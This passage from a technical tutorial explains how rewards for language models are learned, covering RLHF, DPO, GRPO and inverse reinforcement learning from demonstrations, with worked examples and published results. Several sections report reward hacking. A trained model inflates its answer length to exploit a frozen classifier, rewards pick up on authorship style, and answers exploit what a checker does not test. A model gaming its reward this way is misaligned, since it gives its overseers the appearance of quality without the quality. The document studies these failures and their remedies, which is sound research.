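Newer algorithms replace the value network with a comparison of several answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts from each score the average of the others. If three answers score 1, 2 and 0, the adjusted scores are 0, 1.5 and −1.5. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In both cases, adding the same constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change the adjusted scores. This matters because the preference comparisons used to train the reward model do not determine that constant.

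In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, with only supervised training, 43 per cent of the time. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, the preference for their models fell by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65 per cent of the time.

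Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Labellers who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some public language benchmarks, though mixing some of the original next-token training into the reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss.

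### Rewards that a program can check

A trainer doesn't need to infer a reward when a program can check the answer. Zeng and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, was trained on mathematics problems with known solutions and programming exercises with test cases. In one reproduction of that work, a correct answer scores 2 points, an answer that doesn't fully match the solution scores −1.5, and a missing or unreadable answer scores −2. Another point depends on whether the answer has the right format. Training on such a reward is ordinary reinforcement learning, because someone has already specified the reward.

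The checker scores only the properties its rules test. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained on these rules alone, wrote poorly and mixed languages within an answer. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in stages, using checked rewards first and adding supervised fine-tuning and learned preferences towards the end to improve the writing. In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues present checked rewards as fundamental to training reasoning models, and learned reward models as the standard way to train for qualities that people have to judge. Sun and van der Schaar argue that most tasks have no objectively checkable answer, so the reward has to come from someone's judgement.

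### The policy that the penalty leads to

Suppose the reward model is finished and the policy can take any form. For one prompt, the objective is to maximise E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref). Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the terms inside one logarithm gives

E_π[r] − β E_π[ln (π/π_ref)] = −β E_π[ ln ( π / (π_ref exp(r/β)) ) ]

The denominator is not a probability distribution because it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it one:

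π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),  where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers y

The objective is now −β KL(π‖π*) + β ln Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π*.

Take a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0. With β = 1, the weights are 0.5e = 1.36, 0.3e² = 2.22 and 0.2, which add up to Z = 3.78. Dividing by Z gives 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Other values of β give a different balance between reward and closeness to the reference:

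| β | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 0.59 |

This is the maximum-entropy model with the reference policy as its base. If the reference policy gives every answer the same probability, π_ref cancels and leaves exp(r/β) divided by its sum over answers, which is Ziebart and colleagues' formula with cost c = −r/β. Otherwise, each answer's weight is multiplied by its probability under π_ref. Boularias and colleagues' relative-entropy IRL had the same form, with a baseline policy in place of π_ref.

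But the two fields use the formula for different purposes. In maximum-entropy IRL it is an assumption about how the demonstrator behaves, and the learner uses it to infer the reward from the demonstrations. In RLHF the reward is already known by this stage, and the formula describes the policy the trainer wants.

Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. The scale of the learned rewards depends on how consistently labellers choose, so with more consistent labellers, the same β would let the policy move further from the reference.

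### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

In the example, the logarithms of 0.36/0.5, 0.59/0.3 and 0.05/0.2, calculated from the unrounded probabilities, are −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33. Adding ln Z = 1.33 gives back the rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels in that difference. The log-ratios alone show that B is 1 point better than A and that A is 1 point better than C.

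We can therefore put the log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model on the comparisons directly. If people preferred the answer y_w to y_l, the loss is

L = −ln σ( β ln [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training. At the start, π equals π_ref, so every log-ratio is zero and the model gives each answer in a pair an even chance of being preferred. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Wrongly ranked pairs get the same extra weight as they do when fitting a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate.

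The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) is DPO's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, since such rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward has an equivalent of DPO's form. DPO resolves the ambiguity among equivalent rewards by convention, using the one for which Z(x) = 1. The logarithm of the driver's policy was a similar solution.

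### What RLHF keeps from inverse reinforcement learning

RLHF keeps the idea of a latent (unobservable) reward that explains people's choices. It also keeps the Boltzmann-rational model of those choices, applied to the few answers a labeller sees. The reward is also still not unique. Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, so the data do not connect the scores of different prompts. An answer that scores 3 is not necessarily better than an answer to another prompt that scores 1. This does not affect the best policy, but it could mislead someone who uses the scores to find prompts that a model handles badly.

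RLHF does not need annotators who can do the task, although the supervised step still uses demonstrations. It also needs no inner planning loop, because the reward model is trained on fixed pairs of answers and reinforcement learning can start after that training is finished. The reward only has to be higher for the preferred answer than for the other answer in the pair, even if both are bad, and does not have to make the observed behaviour optimal.

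### Whether RLHF is inverse reinforcement learning

Sun and van der Schaar count both RLHF and DPO as IRL because both methods infer an underlying objective from human feedback. However, their table of problem settings lists RLHF and DPO under preference-based reinforcement learning, in a separate row from IRL.

Zeng and colleagues argue more formally that RLHF is IRL with a choice set of two answers. They restrict the optimal policy π* to a pair of answers, so the probability of preferring y_w to y_l is π*(y_w)/(π*(y_w) + π*(y_l)). If π_ref is uniform, this is the Bradley–Terry model, up to the scale set by β.

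The policy restricted to two answers matches the Bradley–Terry model only when the reference policy favours neither answer, as when it is uniform. In the three-answer example, π* gives B a probability of 0.59 and A a probability of 0.36, so the policy restricted to A and B chooses B 62 per cent of the time. With the same rewards, the Bradley–Terry model gives 73 per cent. The difference comes from the reference policy, which favours A. Favouring familiar answers makes sense in a model of writers, who tend to produce them, but a labeller sees both answers on the screen and doesn't have to come up with either.

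One can also argue that RLHF is preference modelling and owes little to IRL. Stiennon and colleagues say that their approach to reward modelling came from "learning to rank", a field that trains systems to order search results using people's ratings or clicks. A labeller writes no tokens and follows no policy in the language model's environment, so she provides none of the behaviour that Ng and Russell's formulation of IRL requires. When whole answers are treated as single actions, there is also no planning to work backwards from. On this view, the reward model is a logistic regression on pairs, which statisticians were using decades before Russell named IRL.

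Some researchers go further and drop the reward. Zeng and colleagues describe three people who rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and a reward model fitted to the pooled votes would rate all three answers equally. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains a network to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then looks for a policy that no other policy can beat on average. In one summarisation experiment, its answers beat those of an RLHF model 59.8 per cent of the time. If training can succeed without a reward, inferring one cannot be essential to learning from preferences. But standard RLHF does infer one, so this argument applies better to the wider field than to the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues.

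The disagreement over whether RLHF is IRL is mostly about how broadly to define IRL. RLHF is not IRL on Ng and Russell's definition, because the labeller is not the agent whose behaviour the reward explains. It is IRL on the broader definition that Jeon and colleagues' work suggests, which treats any human choice as evidence about a reward. The narrower definition is more useful for deciding which IRL results carry over to reward models. Results that depend only on the choice model, such as what noisy comparisons can determine, apply in full, while those about planning and unknown transitions mostly do not. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models*, Wu (2025) avoids the question by grouping RLHF, DPO and GRPO under "learning from rewards".

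### Whether an explicit reward model beats DPO

The first results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO's won 57 per cent. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries won 36 per cent of comparisons with human-written ones and PPO's won 26 per cent.

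In another test, the models had to write positive film reviews, and a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO got a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. A poor reward model cannot explain PPO's lower score in that case, so PPO must have been optimising badly. Better tuning might have improved PPO's results in the other comparisons too.

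Later comparisons tend to favour PPO. Zeng and colleagues report one on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, with the rest ties. Sun and van der Schaar conclude that PPO with an explicit reward model can outperform DPO with careful tuning, but that DPO is more stable and needs less tuning. DPO also takes less memory, since PPO has to store a reward model and a value network alongside the policy.

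Zeng and colleagues also tested the rewards themselves, using models trained on the same preference data. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the explicit reward model picked the right answer 71.15 per cent of the time on average. DPO's implicit reward did so 51.21 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On reasoning questions the figures were 69.22 and 47.33 per cent. DPO trains good policies, so its poor result here may reflect something particular to this setup, and one model of each kind is too few to support a general conclusion.

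One possible cause of the gap is that DPO learns only from the recorded pairs. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three answers, whose probabilities under the reference policy are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. People always prefer the first to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the second answer's probability falls to zero, however the rest is divided between the first answer and the third, which nobody has judged. In RLHF, the third answer's probability stays at zero, because π* multiplies its weight by its reference probability.

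However, the example depends on the reference model giving the third answer zero probability. If it gave that answer even a 1 per cent chance, the comparisons would leave the answer's explicit reward undetermined as well, and RLHF could also give it almost any probability. The result would then depend on how well each network generalises to answers that nobody compared.

Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards, and the optimisation is perfect, RLHF and DPO have the same solutions, regardless of how many preference comparisons there are or what they cover. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and answers sampled from the policy add none. Academic, industrial and open-source evaluations have repeatedly found that the two-stage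 methods do better, even though this reasoning implies that the extra stage should gain nothing.

To find out why, Swamy and colleagues ran controlled experiments on Reddit summaries. They optimised every policy with DPO's loss, so differences between the PPO and DPO algorithms could not explain the results. They found evidence against three explanations, though not enough to rule them out completely: that two-stage training keeps the policy closer to the reference, that a policy's own samples make optimisation easier, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data.

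One proposed explanation for the advantage of training a reward model first is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is easier than solving it. If the rule for a good answer is simple, a network can learn it from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn to write good answers directly. Reinforcement learning then considers only the policies that are best under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all policies. The rule can be simple even if the network that learns it is large, and reward models are often as large as the policy. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink when judging an answer is as hard as writing it.

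DPO is a sensible first choice if the comparisons cover the kinds of answers the model writes and computing power is limited. An explicit reward model is worth the extra computation if many prompts have no comparisons, because it can score new answers to them, as it did for 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT. It can also improve answers without further training, by scoring several candidates so that the best one is returned.

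## Learning a language model's reward from demonstrations

Many organisations have good answers on file but no comparisons between answers. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) gives as examples diagnoses based on patients' health records and conversations between expert support staff and customers. To get comparisons, an organisation would have to pay people to judge pairs of answers, and a hospital may not be allowed to show its records to outsiders. Comparisons can also be noisy, since both answers usually come from the same model and may differ little.

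Supervised fine-tuning can learn from such answers, but it produces only a policy. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, point out that this leaves no explicit objective to inspect or use to choose among new answers. Since 2024, several groups have used IRL to learn a reward function from the same data.

### Scoring demonstrations above the model's own answers

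The Bradley–Terry loss needs a losing answer for every winner. When there are only demonstrations, the language model supplies the losers:

1. The language model writes its own answer to each prompt in the demonstrations.
2. The reward model trains to score each demonstration above the model's answer.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise its score, with the usual KL penalty.
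4. The language model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

This is close to guided cost learning, with text in place of robot motions. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, derive it by looking for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable. The best policy for a reward r is π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, so the log-probability of a demonstration y is

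ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z

The first term does not depend on the reward. The last one, ln Z, is the highest value that any policy π can reach for E_π[r]/β − KL(π‖π_ref). Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding a minimum, so the problem becomes

max over r, min over π:  (1/β)( E_demos[r] − E_π[r] ) + KL(π‖π_ref)

Training the reward model widens the gap between its scores for the demonstrations and its scores for the language model's outputs, while training the language model narrows that gap and keeps it close to the reference model. This procedure doesn't require computing Z. In practice, the reward model is usually trained with the Bradley–Terry loss because, as Zeng and colleagues note, the plain difference in scores could grow without limit.

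As in guided cost learning, the demonstration always wins, even when the model's own answer is better.

### Why the result can differ from supervised fine-tuning

Like IRL, supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. If the reward could be any function, every policy that gives some probability to each of the reference model's answers would be the best policy for some reward, so the two methods would have the same solution. Any advantage of IRL must therefore come from restricting the reward or from how training proceeds.

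Li and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference model, and a single demonstration of the third. Supervised fine-tuning gives the third answer a probability of 1. If the reward has to lie between 0 and 2β, IRL gives it 0.79 and each of the others 0.11. A pretrained model may assign probability to those other answers for good reason, so keeping some of it could be useful. But IRL keeps it only because the reward is limited. Without that limit, the likelihood would keep rising as the third answer's reward grew, and that answer's probability would approach 1.

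Li and colleagues also have a version without a separate reward model. Like DPO, it uses β ln(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward, with the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) had already introduced almost the same algorithm, called SPIN, which treats training as a game between successive versions of a model. In each round, the current version is trained to distinguish the demonstrations from answers generated by the previous version.

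The implicit version is closer to supervised fine-tuning than it looks. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over fresh samples from that model, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one. With fresh samples and a linear loss, the term that lowers the probability of the model's own answers would therefore average to zero, leaving ordinary fine-tuning. The methods differ from fine-tuning because they reuse answers from an earlier version of the model and use a logistic loss, which gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well.

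### Results of self-play and iterated IRL

SPIN's first tests started from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. SPIN used no new human data. Its first round matched DPO trained on 62,000 new preference comparisons, and its second beat DPO on most of the benchmark datasets.

Generating new answers more often takes extra time, and it made no clear difference when Li and colleagues tested it. They trained on 50,000 conversations and averaged the scores on six public benchmarks, which cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and arithmetic. Zephyr started at 59.48, and two rounds of SPIN raised it to 61.02. Of four schedules with more frequent generation, the best reached 61.03 and another reached only 59.85.

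Zeng and colleagues tested the version with an explicit reward model, starting from another 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral, after supervised fine-tuning. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up:

| Model | First question | Follow-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
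| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| IRL, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| IRL, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

After one round, IRL led SPIN by only 0.17. The large gap after two rounds comes from SPIN's collapse, which did not happen when Li and colleagues ran two rounds on Zephyr. The two papers share five authors, so the collapse probably reflects the settings used rather than a misunderstanding of the method.

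Zeng and colleagues also found that the IRL-trained reward model picked the better answer on RewardBench more often than the implicit rewards of SPIN and of the fine-tuned model did. This does not isolate the benefit of IRL, because DPO's implicit reward also did badly on this benchmark against an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons.

IRL can also use a fixed set of demonstrations, without generating any new text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes this approach. Zeng and colleagues describe it as a strong alternative to supervised fine-tuning because it improves the model's performance on the task while keeping its answers varied.

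### Rewards that recognise the author

The reward model can distinguish the demonstrations from the language model's answers by an irrelevant cue, such as writing style. Suppose the demonstrations are diagnoses that doctors wrote in short fragments, while the language model writes in full paragraphs. Reinforcement learning could then teach the language model to write in fragments, even if its diagnoses are poor.

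According to Wiliński and colleagues, Sun and van der Schaar avoid comparing human text with machine text by first fine-tuning the model on the demonstrations, then training a classifier to separate the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. A machine wrote both sets, so the classifier has fewer clues to authorship. Sun and van der Schaar then keep the resulting reward fixed and use it only to pick the best of several answers. This is only a partial remedy because fine-tuning also teaches the model the experts' style, and the reward can't capture anything in the demonstrations that fine-tuning missed.

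A language model can also write the demonstrations. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 harmful requests in each of seven categories, such as insults and physical harm, and prompted a language model to refuse each one after a few short drafts of its reasoning. They trained a reward model for each category to score these refusals above the model's ordinary replies. They then trained the language model with GRPO, making larger updates on requests where its reply differed more from the demonstrated refusal, and called the full method DR-IRL.

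The reward models scored the prepared refusal above the model's reply in 91.1 per cent of pairs. This is the same distinction they had trained on, and the refusals have a recognisable layout of drafts followed by an answer, so the figure does not show that the reward models understand harm. The trained language models are better evidence. On StrongReject, where higher scores mean better resistance to attempts to trick a model into helping with harmful requests, Cheng and colleagues report:

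| Reward used with GRPO | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 0.811 | 0.516 |
| IRL rewards | 0.892 | 0.596 |
| IRL rewards with larger updates on some requests | 0.936 | 0.880 |

On Qwen, changing the size of the updates contributed far more than the IRL rewards did. The IRL models also trained on different data from the standard model, so even the smaller gain may come from the refusals themselves. The models kept their other abilities. Llama answered 88.1 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, up from 85.6 per cent before training.

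### A reward with eight readable features

PARED, a method by Wiliński and colleagues, restricts the reward model's input to eight numbers per answer: its length, the shares of five topics in its text, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to estimate the probability D that the answer is a demonstration, and the reward is ln D. A person can read the coefficients to see what raises the reward, but the reward cannot capture any quality that the eight numbers miss.

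The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children, with a separate classifier for each audience. Given a random demonstration and a random answer from a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, the classifiers scored the demonstration higher 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children. But when the classifiers chose the best of 16 answers by the smaller model, their choice beat a random answer in only 58 per cent of the comparisons that had a clear result. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too alike for selection to help much. It is also easier to distinguish between two models' answers than to rank answers from the same model.

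A model could exploit the reward even though its features were readable. In one experiment, the researchers trained the classifiers once and then froze them while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 learned to raise its score. The coefficients on length were positive, and the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifiers scored the model's answer above the demonstration about 92 per cent of the time.

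Retraining the classifiers on the model's recent answers closed the loophole. Once the model began to write longer answers than the expert, length counted against it, and the average answer length settled near 648 tokens. The version with retrained classifiers won 85.8 per cent of its decisive comparisons against the original model, while the version with frozen classifiers won 58.1 per cent.

Removing length from the features worked almost as well. Without it, the frozen version won 83.7 per cent and the retrained one 84.6. Retraining is therefore most useful when the designer doesn't know which feature the model will exploit, and so can't leave it out in advance.

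### Joint training on demonstrations and comparisons

When both kinds of data exist, the usual practice is to fine-tune on the demonstrations and then fit a reward to the comparisons. The second step can't correct what the first one taught the policy, and the reward model learns nothing from the demonstrations. Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), a method that Zeng and colleagues describe, fits one reward to both by minimising

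L(r) = −γ E[ ln σ( r(demonstration) − r(model's answer) ) ] − α E[ ln σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ) ]

The weights γ and α set how much each kind of data counts. The language model then trains on the reward and writes new answers for the first term. If γ is zero, this is standard RLHF. Ibarz and colleagues similarly labelled the expert's clips as better than their Atari agent's early play.

On RewardBench, a reward model trained this way picked the better answer 72.63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.15 per cent for one trained only on comparisons. The gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.22 to 76.75 per cent, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by about a point. The joint model had more training data, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data rather than from combining the two losses.

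Joint training is most attractive when one kind of data is scarce. A team with thousands of expert answers and a few hundred comparisons could use the comparisons to correct the assumption that the expert's answer is always better. It would have to weight the two kinds of data carefully, because many mediocre demonstrations could otherwise outweigh the comparisons.

### Gains over supervised fine-tuning

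The most relevant comparison for a practitioner is between a reward learned from demonstrations and good supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The published results are for small models:

| Study | Model size | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | With a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Pythia | 1.4 billion | Average of six benchmarks | 37.27 | 37.69 |
| Li and colleagues, Zephyr | 7 billion | Average of six benchmarks | 59.48 | 61.03 |
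| Zeng and colleagues, Mistral | 7 billion | MT-Bench | 5.37 | 6.60 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | StrongReject | 0.470 | 0.892 |
| Wiliński and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | Wins against the original model | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Wiliński and colleagues, Gemma 3 | 4 billion | Wins against the original model | 50.1% | 61.8% |

The Pythia gain is too small to mean much, particularly as it is the best of several settings. For Zephyr and Mistral, the supervised fine-tuning figures come from the starting models, so the models trained with the learned reward had extra training. Li and colleagues defend this choice by citing the SPIN paper's finding that further supervised fine-tuning would make Zephyr worse. The StrongReject scores are not a fair comparison because the fine-tuned model was trained on a different dataset.

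Wiliński and colleagues provide the strongest evidence. They chose the fine-tuned model by its loss on held-out data, then trained it further with the learned reward on the same prompts. The 95 per cent intervals for the two Qwen results do not overlap. DPO, with the demonstrations as preferred answers and the model's own answers as rejected ones, reached 82.0 per cent, so it achieved nearly half the gain without a separate reward model. When PARED started from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, it reached only 72.1 per cent, below supervised fine-tuning alone.

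PARED also used a 27-billion-parameter model's ratings of the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, which supervised fine-tuning did not have. Training the fine-tuned Qwen directly on the average of those two ratings gave 73.8 per cent, less than the learned reward achieved, which suggests that the demonstrations helped by showing how to combine the features. With Gemma, however, training on the ratings directly gave 75.9 per cent, 14 points more than the learned reward. In both cases another language model judged the answers, and it may have favoured the same style as the experts.

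The case for learning from human experts is weaker still, because most of these demonstrations did not come from humans. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for Qwen and Gemma, a language model wrote the refusals used by Cheng and colleagues, and the conversations behind the Zephyr and Mistral results are also machine-written. Human experts make different mistakes from one another. Their style also differs more from a language model's, which would make authorship easier to detect.

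On this evidence, a learned reward can improve a small model after supervised fine-tuning, but it does not replace fine-tuning. The extra step is worth trying if a team also needs a reward for ranking new answers, or has too few demonstrations for fine-tuning to work well. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED raised Qwen's win rate from 57.9 to 65.5 per cent.

### Learning to reason from expert solutions

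Reasoning models mostly train on problems whose answers a program can check. For a proof or a legal argument, there may be expert solutions but no checker. RARO, which Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov proposed in 2025, replaces the checker with a critic that learns to compare the expert's answer with the model's, while the model learns to do better in those comparisons. This brings back the problem of authorship, because the critic can pick out the expert's answer by its notation and layout, which are easier to recognise than a valid argument.

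A demonstration-based reward can also supplement a checker. In VARL, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2026, an answer must first pass the checker, and a classifier then scores how closely it resembles the demonstrations. This can discourage answers that exploit the checker and ignore everything it doesn't test. Wiliński and colleagues report that the classifier used length as a shortcut and made training unstable when given complete stories, and that training was more stable when it was given summarised features instead.

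Energy-based fine-tuning, another 2026 method, rewards the model for answers whose average features match those of the demonstrations, and it needs no classifier. Abbeel and Ng's driving program also matched average features. Here the features are the internal activations of a frozen language model, so researchers don't have to choose them by hand, but they are hard to interpret.

### Reconstructing the reward of a trained model

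Researchers can also apply IRL to a trained language model, using its answers as the demonstrations. An auditor who has the model but not the reward that trained it could try to infer that reward this way. Joselowitz and colleagues did this in 2024 with models trained by RLHF. According to Wiliński and colleagues, Joselowitz's team used a maximum-margin method to fit a network that maps a language model's internal activations to a score, and then fine-tuned other models on the recovered reward.

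An auditor can measure a recovered reward's accuracy by how often it ranks pairs of answers as people do, or as the original reward model did. A highly accurate reward is a useful summary of those rankings, but it may not be the reward used in training, because many rewards rank the same pairs identically.

The earlier example with three answers shows how an auditor could infer the wrong rewards. The reference policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 changed these to 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. If the auditor knows the reference policy and β, they can calculate that B was worth 1 point more than A. If the auditor has only the trained model and assumes that all three answers were equally likely before training, they infer rewards of 1.9, 2.4 and 0. B's lead over A shrinks to half a point because the auditor has mistaken the reference policy's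 higher probability of giving A for part of the reward.

Access to the reference model removes this error, but the reward remains uncertain in other ways. The level of the scores for each prompt is arbitrary, and their scale depends on β. The method also assumes that training reached the best policy for the reward, but training may have stopped early or missed some high-scoring answers. Two rewards may also produce the same behaviour on every prompt tested but different behaviour on others, so an auditor could miss a hidden aim. The auditor can use the recovered reward to choose which prompts to try next, but the model's answers to those prompts are better evidence than the reward itself.

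## When the assumed model of the human is wrong

Suppose the driver can stop for a late coffee, which gives her 3 points that evening but loses her 4 the next day because she sleeps badly. She gives the next day's points half weight, so the coffee seems worth 3 − 2 = 1 and she stops for it. An observer who assumes that she weighs both days equally concludes that the coffee is worth at least 0. Its true value is −1, so an assistant that ordered her a coffee every evening would leave her worse off each time. Under a correct model, several rewards would fit her choices, including the true one. The observer's model rules out the true reward, so more data only makes the observer more confident in a wrong answer.

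The observer can also assume the wrong form of discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Nobody with these rewards and a constant discount factor would join and then go home, so an observer who assumes a constant discount factor would have to conclude that she finds joining itself rewarding.

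Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, describes people better than a constant rate does. Skalse and Abate prove that IRL cannot, in general, recover enough about a hyperbolic discounter's reward to identify the optimal policy.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

One could also describe the coffee drinker as someone who makes no mistake and simply cares half as much about tomorrow. Her behaviour would be the same. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They split a person into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. All of these pairs fit the stop for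 coffee:

| Planner | Reward | Should an assistant order the coffee? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives tomorrow half weight and picks the best option | 3 today, −4 tomorrow | No |
| Gives tomorrow half weight and picks the worst option | −3 today, 4 tomorrow | Yes |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It makes no difference |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Yes |
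| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | No |

Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because each of these descriptions can be extended to cover whatever she does there. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward consistent with her behaviour.

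When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. In every pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The habit explanation adds only a few lines of code to the behaviour, so it is close to this minimum, as are the last two rows of the table. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two changes of sign, so the second row is about as simple as the first.

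The argument has two weak points. It holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, because program length depends on the language and a contrived one could make the sensible pair the shortest. It also relies on a conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the habit. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a planner would have to include the size of each effect. Even without the conjecture, simplicity would still fail because it does not distinguish a reward from its opposite.

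The methods in use all assume a planner, so the theorem does not refute them. It shows that no amount of behavioural data could replace that assumption. People routinely judge what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set. "She would not want to feel worse tomorrow" is one, and it is enough to rule out the second row.

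### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two such assumptions. Both versions of their method assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and both represent the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy.

In the first version, the researchers know the person's reward in some of the tasks. They train the network to predict behaviour in those tasks, then freeze it and adjust the unknown rewards in the other tasks until its predictions match the person's behaviour. In the second version, they know none of the rewards but assume that the person is close to optimal. They first train the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then train the network and the rewards together on the person's behaviour.

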